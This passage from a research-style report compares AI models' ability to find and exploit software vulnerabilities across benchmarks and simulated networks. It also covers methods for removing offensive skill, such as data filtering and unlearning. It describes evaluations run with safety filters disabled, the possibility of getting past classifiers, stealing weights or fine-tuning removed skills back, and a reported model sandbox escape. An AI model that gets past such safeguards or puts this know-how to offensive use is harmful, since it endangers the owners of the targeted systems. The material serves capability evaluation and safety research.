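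The original set contained 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Those thefts were public, so newer models' training data could have included them. For Mythos Preview, Cheng and colleagues used 12 thefts reported after 1 January 2026, later than the training data of any model in the comparison. They gave the models eight attempts per contract and converted the amounts taken into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model, and was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts.

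Dollar totals are easy to understand but erratic as a score. With only 12 contracts, one that holds a lot of money can outweigh several that hold little, and the total also depends on cryptocurrency prices that day. Epoch AI instead uses the share of contracts exploited. Cheng and colleagues report that the simulated dollar total for Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5 has doubled every 0.7 months. This can't continue for long on a set that one model has already completed, even if later models drain the same contracts more thoroughly.

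### The Last Ones

Each of these exploit tests targets a single program, but someone attacking an organisation usually has to get through many machines. To measure how well models can do this, AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours in total. The model starts with access to the network, and its score is the number of steps it completes. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

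In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI later tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a second range that imitates an industrial site, in 3 of 10. By July, the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps on The Last Ones, according to UK AISI and CAISI, and the open-weight Kimi K3 had finished it once.

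The range is easier than a real company's network because nobody is watching it and it has no defensive software. Setting off an alarm carries no penalty, so the model can try one noisy approach after another, whereas a real intruder who trips an alarm at step 5 may be locked out before step 6. The designers also made sure that a complete route to the goal exists. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them.

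A low score on a range is also hard to interpret. When the first version of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower, it got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial equipment, so the result was little evidence of its skill with that equipment either way. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* adds that the ranges can't distinguish a lack of hacking skill from an inability to stick to a long plan. It also reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete The Last Ones, so this test is also becoming too easy to measure further progress. AISI is planning ranges that actively monitor for intrusions and respond to them.

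### One index from about fifteen tests

Two models are often hard to compare because they have been run on different tests, and some of the tests they share are saturated. Epoch AI tried to solve this by combining about fifteen tests into a single index of cyber ability.

Epoch AI adapted the method from its general index of AI capabilities. In the general index, each model has one ability number, C, and each test has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

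score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%, and a much stronger one should score close to 100%. A computer then searches for the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the published scores. A model that has taken only six of the tests still gets a place on the scale, because other models' scores connect those six to the rest. Saturated tests do little to separate the strongest models, which should all score near the top. For the cyber index, Epoch AI also rescaled some tests so that the highest achievable score, such as 65% on ExploitGym, counted as a full score. UK AISI and CAISI combine their own tests in a similar way, on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.

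Epoch AI then drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), meaning the trend would have reached its score about 7 months later. GPT‑5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

GPT‑5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, as sceptics had pointed out. Epoch AI found two reasons for this. Many of the tests were close to saturated, and some of the results came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT‑5.5. Anthropic gave its partners a stronger version in April.

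It seems clear that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, but its lead over GPT‑5.5 depends heavily on the test. Without extra prompts or OpenAI's own tool, Mythos Preview produced 18 full exploits on ExploitBench and GPT‑5.5 produced none. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview had 157 successes to GPT‑5.5's 120, though GPT‑5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to 12. An index hides these differences because it combines results from many tests into one score.

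The index also mostly measures exploit development. Epoch AI found no unsaturated test of finding vulnerabilities in source code, so it used indirect evidence. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on running them. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in discovery may lie mainly in raising fewer false alarms and identifying serious flaws more accurately.

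### Scores in autumn 2026

A newer model soon surpassed Mythos Preview's results. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had produced full exploits in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs, or 54%. This figure counts individual runs, while Mythos Preview's 21 of 41 counts vulnerabilities on which at least one of six runs succeeded. A single run by the newer model was about as likely to succeed as at least one of six runs by the older one. Without extra prompts, Mythos 5.1 earned an average of 11.8 of the 16 capabilities.

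Mythos 5.1 came even closer to the maximum score on a test that Anthropic built with Mozilla, succeeding in 245 of 250 attempts, up from 221 for Mythos 5. The model gets 50 groups of crashes that an earlier Claude model found in Firefox 147. It has to pick out the ones that look useful and exploit them to run its own code, which must copy a secret file. The test leaves out the browser's outer sandbox, so these exploits would not by themselves take over a user's computer.

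Anthropic's own OSS-Fuzz test is much harder. The model gets an entry point into an up-to-date open-source program and must find a flaw without hints, then exploit it as far as it can. It earns 0.2 for a crash and 1.0 for control over what the program does next. Mythos 5.1 earned the full mark on 17 of roughly 830 entry points (about 2%), compared with 13 for Mythos 5, so taking control of well-tested software in one attempt, without a known flaw to start from, was still rare. Mythos 5.1 achieved at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, slightly below Mythos 5's 80.0%, so crash counts alone would have shown no improvement.

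Mythos 5.1 also improved on its predecessor on ExploitGym, which had shrunk to 869 tasks. In these runs, the model under test also judged whether its own exploits had used the right flaw, a weaker check than the two judges used in most of the original study. Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a further improvement in vulnerability discovery.

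### Ability and willingness

A model that refuses to write an exploit scores zero, just like one that tries and fails. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do therefore switch off as many safeguards as they can. Wang and colleagues ran ExploitGym through the access programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic offer to approved security researchers. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with safeguards disabled, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

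GPT‑5.5 solved 120 ExploitGym tasks with OpenAI's normal filters off, but none when Wang and colleagues turned the filters back on and ran it again. In 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before its first action, and in the others it didn't get beyond exploring the environment. The researchers used their ordinary prompts and didn't disguise the requests, so the result doesn't show how well the filters would stop someone determined to get around them.

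Models still refuse some tasks even with the filters off. GPT‑5.4 declined 36 of the ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds, and the open-weight GLM‑5.1 declined 23. A model that stops early, as Opus 4.7 often did, may also score below its ability. Most of these scores are best read as minimums, since more time, better instructions or further attempts could raise them.

The relevant score depends on who might use the model. In Anthropic's capability tests, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 triggered consistently, and when they trigger, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks and published no separate scores for it. For an ordinary Fable user, then, the Opus 4.8 scores are the relevant ones. Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, so its scores are a better guide to what an attacker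 could gain by getting past Fable's safeguards or stealing the model's weights.

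## Does exploit-writing ability come with general coding ability?

People disagree about whether training a model to program better, without giving it any hacking tasks, would also make it better at writing exploits. The by-product view is that it would, because offensive skill comes from abilities that ordinary programming also requires, such as reading code closely, reasoning about what it will do and persisting after failed attempts. The separate-skill view is that programming ability helps but isn't enough, and the model also needs practice at exploitation.

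The answer could easily differ between vulnerability discovery and exploit development. A model has to read code like a careful reviewer to notice that Bookdesk never checks the length of a title, and programmers review code all the time. Using the long title to take control of the library's computer requires working out exactly what the surplus text overwrites. Few programming jobs involve anything like that, although tracking down the cause of a memory error comes fairly close.

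The evidence so far fits well with the view that models learn to find vulnerabilities as a by-product of general improvement, but it is more mixed for exploit development. General improvement seems to bring much of the skill of writing exploits, though later than it brings discovery, and special training can add more.

### Skills that nobody set out to train

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to find or exploit vulnerabilities. They attribute both abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say that the same improvements made the model better at patching.

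Mythos Preview improved on the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, much more at developing exploits than at finding flaws. In a sweep of about a thousand open-source projects, Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest grades and never took full control of a program. Mythos Preview caused 595 such crashes and took full control ten times. Opus 4.6 also found a set of flaws in Firefox but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

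A rival company's model soon reached a similar level. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI saw attack skills emerge in both models from progress in autonomy and programming rather than from explicit training. Anthropic has since attributed whatever cyber skills two weaker models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, have to their general capabilities.

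These statements deserve some weight, because the companies know what they trained their models on. But outsiders can't check them, and a company has reasons to say it didn't set out to build a hacking tool. A model could also learn a lot about exploitation without being explicitly trained to write exploits. Anthropic trains its models partly on public web pages, which include a great deal of security research and many published exploits.

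### Coding and hacking scores across seven models

If offensive skill is a by-product of general ability, models that are better at coding should usually be better at hacking. In December 2025 CAISI, the American testing body, published seven models' scores on coding and hacking tests. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix reported problems in real software projects. CVE-Bench tests whether it can exploit known vulnerabilities in web applications, and Cybench tests whether it can solve capture-the-flag puzzles.

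| Model | SWE-bench Verified | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| GPT‑5 | 63.0 | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.2 | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 54.8 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1‑0528 | 44.6 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| gpt‑oss | 42.6 | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

A correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relationship and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line:

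r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is a model's coding score, y is its hacking score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all seven models. The average is 50.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 46.3 on CVE-Bench. Opus 4 scores 16.2 points above the coding average and 20.4 above the hacking average, so it adds 16.2 × 20.4, or about 330, to the top of the fraction. DeepSeek V3.1 scores 4.3 above in coding but 9.6 below in hacking, so it subtracts about 42. The seven products add up to about 1,140, and the bottom of the fraction is about 1,297, so r is 0.88. The same calculation for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench gives 0.74.

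These are high correlations, but seven models are too few to establish much. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.98 for CVE-Bench and from about −0.04 to 0.96 for Cybench, so the Cybench result is consistent with no relationship. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the models as seven independent cases when three are from DeepSeek and two are from OpenAI. The Cybench correlation also depends heavily on DeepSeek R1, which is weak at everything. Without R1, it falls to 0.45, while the correlation with CVE-Bench barely changes, at 0.85.

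In some pairs of models, the better coder scores lower on at least one hacking test. DeepSeek V3.1 scores 12 points higher than gpt‑oss at fixing software but lower on both hacking tests. Opus 4 is slightly better than GPT‑5 at coding and about equal on CVE-Bench, but scores 27 points lower on Cybench.

Coding may not be the ability that matters most. CAISI's table also includes scores on OTIS-AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. Their correlation with CVE-Bench scores is only 0.52, but their correlation with Cybench scores is 0.78, slightly higher than that of coding scores. The differences could be chance because there are so few models, but the Cybench figure fits a broad version of the by-product view, in which reasoning helps as much as programming.

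Testing more models would narrow the intervals but would not separate the effect of coding practice from that of security practice. Companies often improve many things in one release, so a model with more coding practice may also have had more security practice. Coding and hacking scores would then rise together even if each skill needed its own training.

### Opus 5 and Mythos 5

A model without special security training makes a better test, and Claude Opus 5 is close to that. Anthropic states in its July 2026 system card that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. The card compares Opus 5 with the older Opus 4.8 and the stronger Mythos 5, with safeguards off.

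| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets fully exploited, of about 830 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: average capabilities, of 16, with extra prompts | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 |

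Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but worse at developing exploits. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, Anthropic presents this gap as deliberate because it avoided training Opus 5 on offensive tasks. On that reading, Opus 5 is good evidence that exploit development is a separate skill, because general training was enough for finding vulnerabilities but exploit development needed something more.

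However, Anthropic hasn't said that Mythos 5 received the practice that Opus 5 missed. *Behold Mythos!*, an account of the launch, lists the model's size, training data and training methods as undisclosed. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 is only modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, which had no explicit training in them. So most of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 5 may come from whatever made Mythos Preview strong, which Carlini and colleagues say was general ability.

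The table also contains strong evidence for the by-product view. Compared with Opus 4.8, Opus 5 found crashes on twice as many OSS-Fuzz targets, wrote six times as many Firefox exploits and went from 2 full ExploitBench exploits to 99. If Anthropic's account of the training is right, general improvement produced all these gains. Sonnet 5, which also had no targeted training, produced no full ExploitBench exploits, so models without such training can differ greatly.

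#### How solid the gap is

Opus 5's near-tie with Mythos 5 in discovery may be partly due to the test. The crash rates of these two models and the later Mythos 5.1 were within about a point of each other, even though the models differ in strength, which suggests the test has a ceiling of around 80%. Anthropic also chose entry points with an already known crashing input, which probably leaves out the hardest flaws to find. Mythos 5 might well be better at finding those.

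The gap in full OSS-Fuzz exploits, 13 to 4, is based on few successes. If each success were equally likely to come from Opus 5 or Mythos 5, a split at least that lopsided would still happen about 5% of the time. The Firefox gap, 221 to 131, is too large to be explained by chance.

The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 looks much smaller on ExploitBench. Their average scores, 10.14 and 10.80, are close because the test gives credit for partial progress and both models usually get far toward a full exploit. The number of full exploits is a better guide to what an attacker could do, and Opus 5 produced three-quarters as many as Mythos 5. It produced about three-fifths as many on Firefox and less than a third as many on OSS-Fuzz. The gap may be wider on those two tests because, unlike ExploitBench, they leave the model to choose or find its own flaw, and Opus 5 may be worse at judging which flaws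 are worth pursuing.

In AISI's tests, an earlier version of Opus 5 completed the attack on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as the Mythos models. It also got one step further than any earlier model on a new range called Doing Life, which adds antivirus software and other basic protections, though on average it completed fewer steps than the Mythos models. The weaknesses in these ranges include outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so the model needs patience and planning more than the ability to invent a difficult exploit. Patience and planning do seem to have come with general training. But on CyScenarioBench, the security firm Irregular's set of multi-stage attack scenarios with simulated defenders, Opus 5 solved 33.7%, compared with 47.0% for Mythos 5.

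#### A gap without a separate skill

Exploiting a bug usually takes more correct steps in a row than triggering a crash, and this alone could make two models that find bugs at similar rates differ widely in how often they can exploit them. Suppose crashing Bookdesk takes three correct steps and taking it over takes 20. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would succeed at the crash in 86% of attempts (0.95³) and at the takeover in 36% (0.95²⁰). A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would succeed at the crash in 97% of attempts and at the takeover in 82%.

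The second model looks only slightly better at crashing Bookdesk but more than twice as good at taking it over, even though the two models differ by only four percentage points in one general ability. Real agents can go back and retry a failed step, so actual results would not fit this pattern as neatly. But the example shows why a large gap in exploit development is weak evidence that a model lacks practice at it. It also suggests why the ability to develop exploits might appear suddenly as models improve, and later than the ability to discover vulnerabilities.

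### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits the by-product view less well. It scores well on general tests, but UK AISI and CAISI found that it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. Kimi K3's overall ExploitBench score was 32%, compared with 24% for GLM‑5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such tasks. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while GLM‑5.2 reached step 11.

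Kimi K3 is a very large model, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits, so neither small size nor refusals can explain the result. Size may help, but evidently it isn't enough.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, may explain the gap between Kimi K3's coding and exploit-writing abilities. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, whose classifiers block advanced offensive requests. A developer that collected Fable's answers would therefore get plenty of good code but very few exploits. If Moonshot did this, Kimi K3 would be a natural experiment supporting the view that exploit writing is a separate skill, because it learned to code from a strong model without learning to write exploits.

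That hypothesis is unproven and rests on an accusation. Claude Fable 5 went on general release only about five weeks before Kimi K3 launched, and Anthropic took it offline for part of that time. This left Moonshot little time to copy it, although Moonshot could have used answers from earlier Claude models. In support of the hypothesis, The Decoder notes that the American models showed their full exploit skills only with safeguards disabled. That would have made the skills hard to copy through the public service, but it isn't evidence that Moonshot tried to copy the models.

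A simpler explanation is that Kimi K3 was some months behind. Using a similar ExploitBench measure, Anthropic reported 31% with no full exploits for Sonnet 5 and 40% with two for Opus 4.8. Kimi K3's result looks much like these, and Sonnet 5's can be explained without distillation. The comparison is rough because different organisations ran the tests. But if models produce full exploits only once they are strong enough overall, Kimi K3 may not yet have reached that level. Its strong general scores count against this explanation, unless those tests were too easy to show how far behind it was.

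### Small models and showcased flaws

Discovery poses a different problem for the by-product view, because some cheap, weak models seem to find flaws surprisingly well. In April 2026, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that finds and fixes vulnerabilities with AI, published *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He took flaws that Anthropic had showcased as Mythos Preview's discoveries and gave the relevant code to small models. All eight models recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

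The FreeBSD flaw was a fairly simple memory error. Only one of the eight models fully identified a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and another classified the code as robust. The models' rankings changed from task to task. In a third test, Fort gave more than 25 models a snippet that looks vulnerable but isn't. Several small models classified it correctly, while most of the Anthropic models and nearly all the GPT‑5.4 versions got it wrong. Fort concludes that security ability is "jagged", meaning it doesn't rise smoothly with a model's size, generation or price.

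The usual objection is that Fort had pointed the models at the right code. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities* compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw, when the real job is to find the needle in a haystack. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* also objects that the models had detailed context and hints about what to look for. In the FreeBSD test, Fort told them what the code was for and that one of its inputs came from the network. The equivalent for Bookdesk would be to show a model the dozen lines that read a title, mention that titles come from strangers, and ask whether anything was wrong.

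The models were worse at telling safe code from unsafe code. After a reader raised the question, Fort tested six of them on the FreeBSD code from before and after the fix, giving each model each version three times. They identified the flaw in all 18 runs on the old code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs on the fixed code. Only one model was right every time. A model that calls nearly everything vulnerable will rarely miss a flaw, so the original eight-out-of-eight result is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Fort acknowledges that such false alarms would overwhelm the software's maintainers, and argues that the system around the model has to filter them out.

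AISLE has better evidence from real searches. Fort reports that AISLE's system had found more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects since mid-2025, using models from several companies, and that Anthropic's models were not consistently the best. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) credits AISLE with finding six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, where Mythos Preview found only one. AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, describes a scanner that the company tested on flawed and patched code before trying it on new code, and reports that some small open-weight models did surprisingly well.

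AISLE sells such a system, so it benefits if people believe that the system matters more than the model. But the curl findings are hard to dismiss, and the objection about being pointed at the right code doesn't apply to them, because the system had to find that code itself. They suggest that ordinary models were already good enough for much discovery work if someone with security expertise built the software around them. AISLE's results therefore depend partly on human skill, not only on the models' general coding ability.

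Exploit development looks different even in Fort's account. The small models could discuss whether the FreeBSD flaw was exploitable and what approach might work, but none came up with the method Mythos Preview had used to overcome the main practical obstacle. Several proposed alternatives, but Fort didn't test these and doesn't claim the models could have built a complete exploit. Fort suspects that tools would narrow the gap, since the models answered questions without being able to run anything.

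Discovery and exploit development also help each other. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raises few false alarms partly because it can check whether a suspected vulnerability is real by trying to exploit it. A model that lacks exploit skill has to rely on reading the code, as Fort's models did when they reported flaws in code that was already fixed.

### Special training in exploitation

A good experiment would take two copies of one model, train only one on exploitation, and test both with the same tools and budget. A comparison of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 doesn't meet that standard. Opus 5 may well be smaller, since it costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which shares Mythos 5's underlying model. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how the training data for Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differed.

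GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, the first of OpenAI's specialised models, is a version of GPT‑5.5 for approved defenders. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that it scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 25.95% for ordinary GPT‑5.5. On CyberGym, which requires only a crash, it scored 85.6%, compared with 81.8%. The larger gain on ExploitGym fits the idea that practice matters more for exploit development than for the easier steps, though GPT‑5.5's CyberGym score was already so high that it had little room to improve.

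Its successor, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, is GPT‑5.6 Sol with further training in tasks such as finding zero-days and combining flaws into longer attacks. OpenAI reports that it beat Sol on ExploitGym and was better at finding new vulnerabilities in current open-source software and judging how serious they were. It did worse than Sol on another discovery test, which gives credit for the quality of the written report. OpenAI thinks this is because the model's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed, so the result may be a poor measure of its ability to find flaws.

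GPT‑5.6‑Cyber also refuses less often than Sol, which may explain some of these gains. Without a count of Sol's refusals, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from training on exploitation.

The special training didn't help on ExploitBench, which OpenAI considers the harder of the two exploit tests. With the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol, a general-purpose model, did better than GPT‑5.6‑Cyber and used its tokens more efficiently. OpenAI says that Sol also roughly matches Mythos Preview on ExploitBench with about a third of the output tokens. A general model can evidently become very good at difficult exploits and outperform a version of itself with extra training.

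The turn limit accounts for part of the gap. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber tends to reason at greater length, so a fixed number of turns may suit it less well. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns. OpenAI says the model improved on some specialised tasks "that we directly trained for". Such training may therefore teach a model particular kinds of exploit work without making it better at exploitation in general.

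## Removing offensive skill while keeping coding skill

If extra practice can add exploit skill to a model, leaving practice out might reduce that skill. If this worked cleanly, the model could still repair Bookdesk well but couldn't take over a library's computer. The idea is most attractive for open-weight models, because people who download the weights don't get the developer's classifier with them, whereas every copy would lack a skill the model never learned.

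Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's pretraining data, leave certain tasks out of its later training, or train it on everything and try to remove the offensive skill afterwards. Any of these will probably weaken some harmless skills too. The best way to measure that loss is to train a second model the same way but without the intervention, then compare the two on ordinary coding and hacking. Such comparisons are rare because training a large model twice is expensive.

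### Leaving out text

A programmer's article about Bookdesk might have ten paragraphs on how the program reads catalogue files and why it should check the length of titles, and one on how to use a long title to take control of the computer. A document filter must either keep the whole article or discard the ten good paragraphs along with the harmful one. A token filter works on individual tokens, so it can target only the harmful paragraph, either by hiding its tokens from the model or by letting the model read them without learning to predict them.

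Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared token filtering with document filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch, then measured how well each predicted text on medicine and on neighbouring subjects such as biology. Token filtering reduced medical skill as much as document filtering did, while harming other skills less. Its effect grew with model size. At the largest size, token filtering left a model about as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

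### Leaving out practice

After learning from text, a model usually goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, software grades the results, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. A developer who wants less offensive skill can drop the tasks that reward breaking into something, such as capture-the-flag puzzles, and keep the ones that reward fixing bugs or adding features.

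The boundary between offensive skill and coding skill is unclear. Reproducing a crash before fixing it is normal maintenance, but it is also one of the basic steps in exploit development. Wu and colleagues suggested that models practise small attacks on their own code to learn to write it more securely, and a strict filter would remove that practice too. A developer who checks only whether the filtered model's code still works could therefore miss that it has become less secure.

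### Removing a skill afterwards

Unlearning tries to remove a skill from a model that already has it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a small open-weight model so that hazardous text disrupted its internal activity while ordinary text affected it nearly as before. The model's score on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks fell from 44.0% to 28.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but the drop was much larger on that test's computer security questions, which are mostly harmless.

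Unlearning is often shallow. Anyone with the model's weights can fine-tune it (train it briefly on chosen examples), which can quickly bring the knowledge back.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by reserving some of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject during training. Text labelled as that subject could change only the reserved parameters, which the researchers deleted at the end. As stand-ins for an unwanted subject, they used one language in a model trained on two, and biology in a model trained on English Wikipedia.

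The method, called selective gradient masking, is meant for cases where the labels are unreliable. If a filter misses a page of biology, the model learns it. With selective gradient masking, much of what the model learns from the missed page still ends up in the reserved parameters, which the researchers later delete. When some labels were wrong, the method removed the unwanted knowledge with less damage to the model's other knowledge than filtering caused. Restoring the biology also took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after the kind of unlearning that Li and colleagues used.

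### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The main public case involving hacking is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced about a week after China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced this to security tasks in reinforcement learning and security content in the text for mid-training, a stage between initial training and reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

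Maier concludes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. That seems generous, since a security task gives a model practice at security whatever the developer intended.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with the standard defences on. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81.0%. The predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, according to Constantin.

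Filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it removed only about a sixth of the unfiltered version's 57-point gain over Kimi K3. An attacker can also try again. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the unfiltered version would succeed in about 54% of single attempts and the released model in about 43%. Five attempts with the released model would then succeed more often than three with the unfiltered one.

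Even the drop of 9.5 points may be partly luck. Constantin gives a fourth score from the same test, 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The four scores match 7, 17, 18 and 19 successes out of 21, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it has 21, the filtered model solved two fewer tasks, a gap that could easily appear between two runs of the same model. The test would need roughly a hundred tasks for a 9.5-point drop to be convincing. The jump from Kimi K3 to the released model, from 7 tasks to 17, is too large to dismiss as luck.

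The experiment also filtered only the later stages of training. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with more training, so the filtering could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned about exploits. Rathi and Radford filtered from the beginning, and Moonshot might have seen a larger effect if it had done the same.

#### What happened to the coding scores

The released model is a much better programmer than Kimi K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, and Moonshot AI gives results from an internal test of long coding tasks.

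| Test | Kimi K3 | K3.1 Pro as released |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding agents) | 13% | 67% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |
| Moonshot's long coding tasks | 55.95% | 61.2% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (security) | 58% | 95% |
| Cyber Index (security) | 41 | 64 |

These figures show that a developer can filter out cyber data and still end up with a strong coding model. However, K3.1 Pro also had far more training than Kimi K3, which could have hidden a substantial loss of coding skill from the filtering. Coding scores for the unfiltered version would help measure any such loss, but Moonshot does not appear to have published them. The security scores rose along with the coding scores, as the by-product view predicts.

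A comparison with DeepSeek weakly suggests that the filtering was selective. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Terminal-Bench scores of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro and 42.3% for a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's model is far behind on Terminal-Bench but slightly ahead on Moonshot's exploit test. Other results don't fit this pattern, since DeepSeek's model has a small lead on another coding test, DeepSWE, and K3.1 Pro is ahead on the Cyber Index, 64 to 57.

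None of the coding tests in 问舟's table measures whether a model's code is secure, which is where a loss seems most likely.

#### Whether the skill would come back

Moonshot does not appear to have tested whether fine-tuning restores the missing skill. This gap is important because the weights are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. OpenAI ran such a test before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI trained the model on capture-the-flag puzzles to see how dangerous someone else could make it, and that the result was still weaker than OpenAI's o3.

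The model's size gives some protection. 问舟 puts the full weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, which is too much for an ordinary home computer. A well-funded group could rent the necessary machines, but it might see little reason to, because the released model already solves four-fifths of Moonshot's tasks.

#### How capable the released model is

Outside tests suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a strong attacker as released. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new cyber ranges. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the Doing Life range in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for Mythos 5. K3.1 Pro also completed a harder version once, which Mythos 5 narrowly failed to do. Neither model completed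 the hardest range, Zero Energy. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

With ten attempts each, 3 against 2 is effectively a tie. The ranges also had no human defenders. AISI did not test an unfiltered version, so its results don't measure the effect of the filtering. But the filtered model, which anyone can download, roughly matched one that Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders and infrastructure providers six months earlier.

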